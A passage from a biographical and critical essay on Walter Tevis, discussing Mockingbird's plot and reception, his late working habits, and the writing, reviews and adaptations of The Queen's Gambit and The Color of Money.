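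A machine then helps Bentley leave. The mall's garage holds "thought buses", which drive themselves and read minds, but their doors won't open. He has kept a robot repair manual, mainly because he could copy poems onto its blank pages. Using the manual and a chisel, he ruins two buses, then knocks two lumps off a third. One had stopped the bus from running and the other had stopped it from communicating.

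The thought bus is good company for Bentley. It tells him that he is lonely, that it knows of no God, and that it hopes he finds Mary Lou. It explains that its makers gave all thought buses kind feelings and that the buses like their work. Bentley thinks this is better programming than people get, and the bus agrees.

Both the bus and Spofforth exist to look after people. The bus gets everything it wants from its work, while Spofforth has a man's desires but must work as a servant, and his makers refused to let him quit. The novel's case against the makers is strongest when it shows that they built a kind, happy bus and then put a device in its head to keep it quiet.

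Mary Lou finds a solution before Bentley reaches her. Spofforth wants her to have an abortion. She refuses, and offers to push him off the Empire State Building once the baby is born and she has recovered. He can't kill himself, but a human can kill him. He could have asked someone during the previous hundred years, although people who notice his black earlobes, the mark of a robot, tend to look away and apologise. In return for Mary Lou's help, he agrees to stop the contraceptive pills. Bentley arrives to find her with a daughter, Jane. They all go up the tower, Spofforth dies as he wanted, and the couple prepare to leave New York with the child.

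### What Tevis thought the book was about

In Wolinsky and colleagues' 1981 interview with Tevis, Richard Lupoff suggested that *Mockingbird* portrays a tyranny that uses coaxing instead of whips. Tevis agreed and added, "And nobody much is doing it." He described the novel's government as "just a silly voice coming from a computer somewhere". He said people could do whatever they pleased if they only knew it, then remembered that Bentley gets locked up and changed this to almost whatever they pleased.

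Bentley comes to a similar view on the night he steals the bus. He imagines the people who planned his world, now long dead, as serious men with greying temples and perhaps a pipe, who often spoke of compassion and wanted to abolish poverty, illness and pain. Hardly any state is left in the novel, and its most intelligent machine wants to die. *GUIALECTURA SINSONTE*, a reading guide from the Spanish publisher Impedimenta, therefore gets the book nearly backwards when it describes it as a prophecy of state control in favour of artificial intelligence.

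Tevis said that the bleak picture of literacy in Mockingbird came from his twenty-five years as an English teacher. The novel is often traced to his classroom, and a blog post from UAB, the Autonomous University of Barcelona, reports that he got the idea when he realised his students did not care for reading. The post treats this as a teacher's worry about falling standards, but when Wolinsky asked Tevis whether he saw a decline, he said he had seen "a bit", and then that Americans "didn't read books in 1949 when I started teaching" either. He said television had only "deepened the slack of the slackjaws".

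Tevis also thought that the novel sometimes weakened into an attack on television and the modern world, and he wasn't convinced by everything in it. But he did believe that it is "very bad for people to find substitutes for living their lives". His own substitute had been drink, and for him *Mockingbird* was about "coming out of alcoholism", though he didn't insist that readers take it that way. The parallel isn't exact, because Bentley gives up sopors but loads two cases of whisky onto the bus.

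In Earl Ingersoll's "A Conversation with Walter Tevis", published in the journal *Extrapolation* in 1985, the year after Tevis died, Tevis grouped the loss of reading with television and drugs as signs of passivity. He saw Bentley's story as a movement from passivity to activity. He was using the materials of science fiction to write about spiritual life in the present, and did not mean the book as a prediction.

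Tevis is mainly comparing two ways of watching, which partly answers the objection in Science Fiction Ruminations that old media enrich people in the novel while modern media ruin them. Bentley learned nothing from the old sound films he watched as a student, including *The Sound of Music*, because he used them to change his mood. He learns from the silent films because he has to stop the projector and work out the words. Tevis's comparison does favor the old films, since the television shows in the book never require that effort.

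### Where Spofforth came from

Tevis took his robot, Spofforth, from films and books. In the 1981 interview he talked at some length about King Kong, who had moved him greatly when he was five or six, but said nothing about real robots or computers. He had noticed that the non-human character in such stories carries the strongest feeling, especially when the human characters are stick figures. He grouped Frankenstein's monster and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with Kong. He and Ingersoll also connected Spofforth's sexlessness and self-repairing body to Kong and the monster, and described Spofforth as capable of love.

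Tevis makes the debt to King Kong explicit. Spofforth tests Bentley's reading on a newspaper headline in a Kong film, and when Mary Lou pictures Spofforth on the tower, she thinks of him as the ape and herself as the girl. The opening also drew on Tevis's own suicide attempts. He modelled its place in the book on *The Scarlet Letter*, Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel about an adulteress, which begins and ends with its heroine on a public scaffold. He pointed out that the whole town watches Hester Prynne, but nobody is there to look at Spofforth.

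Tevis did no research. He was tempted to watch silent films while writing *Mockingbird*, but decided that it would be "a dodge to avoid the typewriter". This probably explains why Science Fiction Ruminations could not identify some of the films in the novel, although it recognised a horse in a hat from Harold Lloyd's *Speedy*.

### What reviewers made of it

Kirkus Reviews (1979) called *Mockingbird* "skillful but awfully grumpy". The reviewer thought it solid as a science fiction parable, but complained that Tevis harped on his dislikes and made the mythic parallels too obvious. The second complaint is hard to dispute in the case of Eden, since Bentley meets Mary Lou in a reptile house, among robot snakes and a plastic fruit. Tevis himself said the book weakened into an attack on the modern world, which supports much of the first complaint.

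Kirkus dated its review 1 January 1979 and gave a publication date later that month, a year before the novel came out. This may be a mistake, but the book's Library of Congress number begins with 78, which suggests that cataloguing started in 1978. Doubleday may have planned to publish the novel in 1979 and then postponed it. If so, Tevis had finished it by the end of 1978, the year he left Ohio.

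Michael Bishop, a science fiction writer, reviewed *Mockingbird* for *The Washington Post* in March 1980 and found it engrossing. He admired its storytelling but thought Doubleday had gone too far in comparing it to *Brave New World* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, since little in it was new. Penguin Random House still quotes the *Post*'s prediction that later generations would "periodically rediscover" the novel.

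Reviews in the specialist magazines were less favourable. In *Foundation*, Colin Greenland preferred *The Man Who Fell to Earth*. He found the plot of *Mockingbird* formulaic and its ending too easy, though he accepted that Tevis was sincere about people and machines. Bill Carlin, in *Vector*, also found the plot derivative but thought the novel's sincerity and simple prose made up for this. Bruce Gillespie, in *SF Commentary*, called the novel "remarkably bad" and objected that Tevis had imagined a future without literacy too simply. *Mockingbird* was nominated for the Nebula Award, which American science fiction writers give to their peers, but lost to Gregory Benford's *Timescape*.

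Greenland has a point about the ending. One push gives Spofforth what he wants and frees everybody else. Tevis told Wolinsky and colleagues that he had made the ending "deliberately hopeful" because he felt hopeful himself. But the schools have sterilised nearly everyone of Mary Lou's age, and stopping the pills won't undo that. The future of the species seems to rest on very few people, perhaps only on her and a baby, so the hope is easier to believe for two people than for mankind.

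### Later readings

Jorge Contreras, a legal scholar, included *Mockingbird* in a 2022 bibliography of law and science fiction. He argues that it reverses the usual pattern of dystopias, in which the collective crushes the individual. In Tevis's world the law enforces privacy and introversion and makes ordinary company an offence. This seems a useful way to understand the book's politics, and it agrees with what Tevis said about substitutes for living. The slogans all promise freedom or self-development, but they leave people unable to help one another.

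In *Robot Suicide* (2023), Liz Faber is less comfortable with Spofforth's death. Faber reads it in terms of voluntary euthanasia and eugenics, and connects his black body, his lack of genitals and the comparison with King Kong to the way people have treated racial and disabled outsiders. Plenty in the text supports this. Whatever their own race, his makers grew a black man to serve people, left out his sexual organs "to avoid distractions" and marked his ears so that nobody would mistake him for a person. Tevis discussed Kong in 1981 without mentioning race, and he plainly meant the comparison as sympathy. That doesn't answer Faber, because the story still ends with a future for the human couple and a merciful death for the black robot. However, Spofforth has wanted to die for a century, and in the novel the blame falls on the engineers who overruled him.

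Jen Fawkes discusses machine consciousness in a November 2025 essay for *The Cincinnati Review*. Fawkes finds Spofforth uncanny because of his copied memories, leftover feelings and inability to end his life, and argues that readers see him as both human and not human. Tevis's own explanation, that the people in such stories are usually stick figures, works less well for *Mockingbird* because Bentley and Mary Lou are well-developed characters. Fawkes's explanation fits the novel better because it doesn't depend on the humans being dull.

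James Wallace Harris, writing on Classics of Science Fiction in 2023, thought Mockingbird "a perfect novel for the 2020s" because of its artificial intelligence and its failing civilisation. But he noted that the robots are in decline too. Nobody in the book is building better ones, and most of the trouble comes from old equipment that nobody repairs.

Searchlight Pictures announced a film of *Mockingbird* in April 2022, with Alma Har'el as director and J. Miles Dale among the producers. By mid-2026 it seemed not to have moved past the announcement.

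## What did he write in his last years, and how has it lasted?

Tevis moved to New York in 1978 and wrote there full-time until he died in 1984. After *Mockingbird* he published a story collection and three more novels, though halfway through he told interviewers that he still had writer's block.

### Fast, and often idle

In the 1981 interview with Wolinsky and colleagues, Tevis said he usually wrote a short story in one sitting, or in two days at most. He never outlined, because his best ideas came at the typewriter, and he triple-spaced his pages to leave room for revisions. When he was "hot" he worked almost to exhaustion, then spent a long time staring at the ceiling, wondering why he was a writer. He wished he could manage four hours a day, five days a week.

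His nephew, who often visited him, saw much the same thing. Balke (2021), in *We talked about addiction and pathology in our family*, remembers Tevis spending hours of the working day reading at random and making excuses for it. Once the ideas came together, he wrote quickly and, according to Balke, rarely needed to revise.

His papers suggest a more careful writer. The Lilly Library has chapter outlines for *The Color of Money*, an outline for *The Steps of the Sun* and many folders of draft pages for *The Queen's Gambit*, some of them marked "Disorderly pages". He wrote *The Color of Money* after the 1981 interview, so its outlines don't contradict what he said then. The outline for *The Steps of the Sun* is harder to explain, because he was already working on that book. But it is undated, and he may have written it after the interview to help sell the book. He probably started his novels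 without a plan and made one when he needed it.

The papers also include two dialogues between Tevis and his own books, one with *The Queen's Gambit* and one with *The Color of Money*. The catalogue doesn't explain them, but Tevis was in therapy during these years, and they look like an exercise for getting past a block.

### Far from Home

Doubleday published Tevis's *Far from Home* in 1981. It combines science fiction stories from the 1950s and 1960s, such as "The Big Bounce", with stories he wrote around 1980. The later stories are much more personal, as titles like "Daddy" and "A Visit from Mother" suggest.

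In "Rent Control", a couple discover that time stops for the rest of the world while they lie in bed together, so they spend more and more of their lives there. Tevis told Wolinsky and colleagues that the story came from living with a woman in New York for about a year and realising that he was too closely and "too narcissistically" involved. He said he could use psychological material comfortably in science fiction, but if he wrote about himself directly "it would be a mess". Unlike the inventions in his early stories, the stopped time in "Rent Control" is a literal version of what he felt.

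### The Steps of the Sun

Tevis wrote most of *The Steps of the Sun* before *The Queen's Gambit*, though both came out in 1983. Its working title was "Belson", after its hero, a very rich and impotent man in a future America that is running out of energy. Belson makes an illegal space flight and, on one planet, finds "safe uranium" that could solve the energy shortage. Another planet turns out to be alive, motherly and generous. He brings its gifts home and recovers, and perhaps the Earth does too.

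SF Encyclopedia's *Tevis, Walter* says that "too often the plot fades away into psychodrama". Judging by the summary alone, this seems plausible. The story of an impotent man who finds a loving mother the size of a planet is a fantasy about one person's troubles, and it sets the energy crisis aside while he works through them. The same method suited "Rent Control", which had only one idea to develop, but a novel needs more.

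Tevis himself may have been getting tired of science fiction. While working on "Belson", he told Wolinsky and colleagues that inventing a world became "shrill" after a while. He wanted to write a realistic novel next, with sentences like "He lit up a Marlboro and stepped into his Chevette."

### How a chess book became The Queen's Gambit

The realistic novel was *The Queen's Gambit*, and he wrote it fast. The Lilly Library has a corrected rough draft from April 1982 and a final draft dated 30 June 1982. If he began it after the October interview, it took him about eight months at most.

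He had been trying to write about chess for much longer. In 1974 *The Atlantic Monthly* sent him to report on the National Open in Las Vegas, and he also played in it. The Ringer's *The Man Who Brought ‘The Queen’s Gambit’ to Life* (2020) quotes his article. In two days he lost four games, including one to a blackjack dealer from the hotel and one to "a tight-lipped, pretty girl named Mary Lasher", who made him resign after eleven moves. He then lost $50 at roulette. He later said that chess players sometimes showed a "vicious aggressiveness" he had never seen in a poolroom.

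His papers include an outline for a nonfiction book called "Chess in America", which the library places before the novel, and a typescript of an early form of the novel called "Chessbook". The novel also drew on a chapter Tevis had abandoned. *Chess Life*, the magazine of the American chess federation, gave much of its May 1983 issue to *The Queen's Gambit*, and the Chess.com post *Tevis —May 1983*, by batgirl, reproduces its review and a profile of Tevis by Marcy Soltis. Tevis told Soltis that about ten years earlier he had written one chapter of a novel and dropped it. In that chapter Beth is a 25-year-old alcoholic who has rented a farmhouse in Ohio to study endgames. She is about to defend her United States title, and she puts gin in her instant coffee before sitting down at the board.

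Beth may be connected with Mary Lasher, but it is unclear whether the chapter came before or after Las Vegas. "Ten years" before the spring of 1983 would put it slightly before, but ten is a round number, and the outline for "Chess in America" has no date. When Tevis returned to the idea, he made Beth eight years old and gave her tranquillisers instead of gin.

Tevis liked to say that he had never researched a novel. He hardly needed to for *The Queen's Gambit*, because he had played in nearly twenty tournaments, had once owned forty or fifty chess books and had watched the 1975 United States Championship at Oberlin, Ohio. He was surprised to find the country's best players competing in a setting with less class than a good high-school basketball game, and he used this in the book. His own rating was 1423, about that of an ordinary club player. He did build Beth's games from moves in real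 nineteenth-century tournaments, but he didn't talk to any women who played chess.

The consultation notes among Tevis's papers come from Bruce Pandolfini, a chess master and teacher. Pandolfini told Northwest Chess (2024) that Tevis and Anne Freedgood, the editor at Random House, asked him to review the chess in the summer of 1982. Tevis already had a final draft by then. Pandolfini also said he thought of the title at their first meeting. He was recalling this more than forty years later, but the name "Chessbook" suggests that Tevis needed a title.

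### Beth Harmon

Beth loses her parents in the opening paragraph and goes to a shabby Kentucky orphanage, where the staff give the children tranquillisers to keep them quiet. She comes to depend on the pills. In the basement she finds Mr Shaibel, the janitor, playing chess alone, and persuades him to teach her. He beats her in four moves. That night she replays the game in her head to find her mistake, and within a couple of months she is beating him regularly.

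Soon she plays Shaibel and a man from the local chess club at the same time, while looking out of the window at a bush. She opens both games with the Queen's Gambit, in which White moves the queen's pawn forward two squares and then offers Black the pawn beside it in return for control of the centre. She announces mate in three without turning round. Then the staff catch her stealing tranquillisers, and the principal forbids her to play.

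Four years later Alma Wheatley, a kind woman who drinks, adopts Beth. According to Balke, Tevis based Mrs Wheatley largely on his mother. Beth wins the Kentucky championship at thirteen and is US champion at eighteen, but by then she has started drinking too. After a long binge she loses badly to a weaker player and wonders whether she has destroyed her gift. She recovers and goes to Moscow to face the Soviet grandmasters, including the strongest, Borgov. In the last scene, alone in Moscow after the tournament, she challenges an old man in a park to a game.

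Tevis said that much of this was about him. Staff at the children's hospital in California had given him phenobarbital, a sedative, three times a day. "I loved it," he said, and he thought it might be one reason he became an alcoholic. In a 1983 interview with *The New York Times*, quoted by the magazine Bustle, he said that Beth's dependence came from that experience, and that writing about her was "purgative" but painful. Two years earlier he had noticed that all his books contained some kind of imprisonment. Of these, the orphanage is the closest to his own confinement in the hospital.

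He also called the novel a "tribute to brainy women". He gave Soltis a more practical explanation as well, saying that his male characters had started to sound too much alike. Beth avoids women's tournaments because Tevis thought they reinforced the idea that women were inferior, and he wanted chess to be "a sexless game".

The Nation complains that Beth is female in anatomy and pronouns "and nothing else". That is harsh but partly deserved, because Tevis gave Beth his own childhood, his drinking and his dislike of studying endgames, and consulted no woman who had lived a life like hers. But he also let a girl be brilliant, cold and obsessive without apologising for it or making her sex the subject of every match.

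He was nervous about anyone finding real people in the book. He admitted only that Borgov had the eyebrows of a younger Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. He told Soltis that the trouble over Minnesota Fats had made him careful. He also claimed never to have heard of the player who took that name, though the typescript of *The Hustler* makes that hard to believe.

### What reviewers made of it

Gerry Dullea, who had taught fiction and knew chess, reviewed the novel for *Chess Life*. He thought Beth would remind many readers of Bobby Fischer, the American who won the world championship in 1972, and praised how Tevis conveyed the terror and elation of tournament play. He ranked the book second to Vladimir Nabokov's *The Defense* among chess novels and found only a few mistakes about tournament procedure.

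Other players were less forgiving, and Chess History's *Bruce Pandolfini* records their objections that the novel has too few draws, although masters draw a large share of their games, and that Beth keeps meeting her strongest opponents in the final round. Hugh Myers, a player from Iowa, thought that someone should have corrected the technical flaws and blamed the choice of Pandolfini as consultant. But the shortage of draws and the final-round meetings are part of the plot, and a consultant could hardly have changed them without spoiling the suspense.

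The suspense worked on readers who didn't play chess. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books who barely knew the rules called the novel "a thriller in the most genuine sense of the term". The reviewer found the real drama in Beth's talent and thought her addiction "merely a dramatic device". The Los Angeles Times took almost the opposite view in 1987, that the book was really about an alcoholic teenager learning to survive.

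The second reading seems closer. Beth discovers the pills at about the same time as the chessboard in her head, and uses both to get through the night. She can't simply give up the pills and keep her gift, because for years she isn't sure the gift works without them.

### The Color of Money

Tevis then returned to Eddie Felson, the hero of *The Hustler*, in *The Color of Money*. Eddie is now about fifty, with a failed marriage and fifteen years of running a poolroom behind him. In the summer of 1983, Eddie travels to Florida to persuade Minnesota Fats to join him in exhibition matches for a small Kentucky cable company. Fats has retired comfortably and photographs birds in the mangroves.

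The game changed while Eddie was away. He grew up on straight pool, in which each ball is worth a point and a good player can score many in one turn. The money is now in nine-ball, in which players must hit the lowest-numbered ball first and whoever pockets the nine wins, so a single shot can decide a game. Fats tells him he isn't ready. Eddie practises by playing eight-ball for money in Southern bars, then works his way up to the big tournaments.

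Tevis had written *The Hustler* about the limitations of talent, and the sequel is about what happens to talent when its owner stops using it. The Los Angeles Times pointed out the sequel's "oblique parallels" with Tevis's seventeen-year gap. When Eddie's girlfriend tells him he has sat on his talent for twenty years, he answers, "I'm not sitting on it now." By then Tevis could have said the same, having published several new books.

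He also wanted the money. A speaker in the KET documentary says so, and Aaron Priest, his agent for the book, told the Los Angeles Times much the same. They could have had a hardcover deal, but Warner Books thought a sequel to *The Hustler* would earn far more as a paperback original. "Let's take the money," Tevis said. After the reviews of *The Queen's Gambit*, he felt he didn't need the prestige of a hardcover, and he expected to write other books.

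Tevis finished the final copy of the novel on 13 February 1984. Balke recalls that early that year Tevis, who had once smoked two packs a day, felt a pain in his chest while exercising at his gym. Surgeons found lung cancer that had spread too far to remove. Warner published *The Color of Money* on 1 August 1984, and Tevis died in New York on 9 August, at 56. (Balke gives the date as 11 August, but the official website also gives 9 August, and Balke misdates *The Hustler* as well, placing its publication in Tevis's early twenties.) Tevis is buried in Richmond, Kentucky, according to the New York State Literary Tree.

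### Why the film left the book behind

Tevis had written his own screenplay. He says in the documentary that he had just finished it for 20th Century Fox, and his papers include a draft dated 19 December 1983, when he was still revising the novel. Paul Newman had seen the book before any publisher bought it. But Martin Scorsese's 1986 film used a new script by the novelist Richard Price, which kept only the title and the idea that Eddie returns. In Price's version, Eddie takes a gifted young player (Tom Cruise) on the road.

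Minnesota Fats is missing from the film, which removes the friendship that starts Tevis's story. EBSCO attributes his absence to Newman's aversion to having Jackie Gleason in the film, but Newman and Scorsese said they tried to include Fats and he always seemed tacked on. Their account is more plausible, since a film about an old player and his young pupil has little for a second old player to do. Newman won his Academy Award for the film.

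### After 2020

Several later writers have rated Tevis above the "second rank" in which he placed himself. Penguin Random House quotes Michael Ondaatje, who rereads *The Queen's Gambit* every few years "for the pure pleasure and skill of it", and Jonathan Lethem, who calls Beth "an unforgettable creation". Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, but Ondaatje's habit of rereading the novel is still a sign of real admiration.

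Film-makers were slower to adapt *The Queen's Gambit*. Producers considered it as early as 1983, and the editor who published Balke's memoir once bought an option and wrote a script, but no film was made. Netflix released a seven-part series in October 2020, with Anya Taylor-Joy as Beth. Pandolfini also worked on the series, devising 92 chess positions. According to Penguin, more than 62 million households watched it in the first month, though Netflix then counted anyone who had watched for two minutes. The series won eleven Emmys, all listed on Tevis's official website, *Walter Tevis (1928-1984)*.

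By January 2021 the novel had spent nine weeks on the *New York Times* paperback bestseller list, nearly 38 years after it came out. Vintage then reissued all six of his novels, several of them in February 2022, according to Fresh Fiction's *The Color of Money*. A television sequel to *The Man Who Fell to Earth* appeared the same year.

The reissues gave critics a chance to judge his work as a whole. *The Nation* admired his understanding of addiction and the joy his characters take in doing something well, but found him "never terribly good at imagining alternate worlds" and thought that any humour in his novels must be "a careless mistake". The first complaint is fair when applied to *The Steps of the Sun*, but the second is wrong, because the scenes in *Mockingbird* where Bentley puzzles over silent films are deliberately funny.

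Vintage scheduled *The King Is Dead*, the first complete collection of Tevis's stories, for publication on 14 February 2023. Brockmeier, who wrote the introduction, calls Tevis "an absolutely essential writer" in *Walter Tevis’s Complete Stories*. The collection brought back the pool stories that Tevis had not wanted to reprint, so readers can now compare them with *The Hustler*.

Later that year, *Mitski, Eboni Booth, and Whitney White Join the Creative Team* (Buchwald, 2023) reported plans for a stage musical of *The Queen's Gambit*, with songs by Mitski. Neither the musical nor Kowars's biography seems to have appeared yet.

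Publishers have kept issuing new editions of Tevis's books. A new paperback of *The Color of Money* is dated May 2025 by the bookseller The Nile. In August 2026, Matej Bogataj reviewed a Slovenian translation of *The Man Who Fell to Earth* for the magazine *Mladina*. A week later, in *El rey ha muerto. Los relatos completos, Walter Tevis (Impedimenta, 2026)*, Jiménez (2026) welcomed the Spanish edition of Tevis's complete stories as the work of a master.
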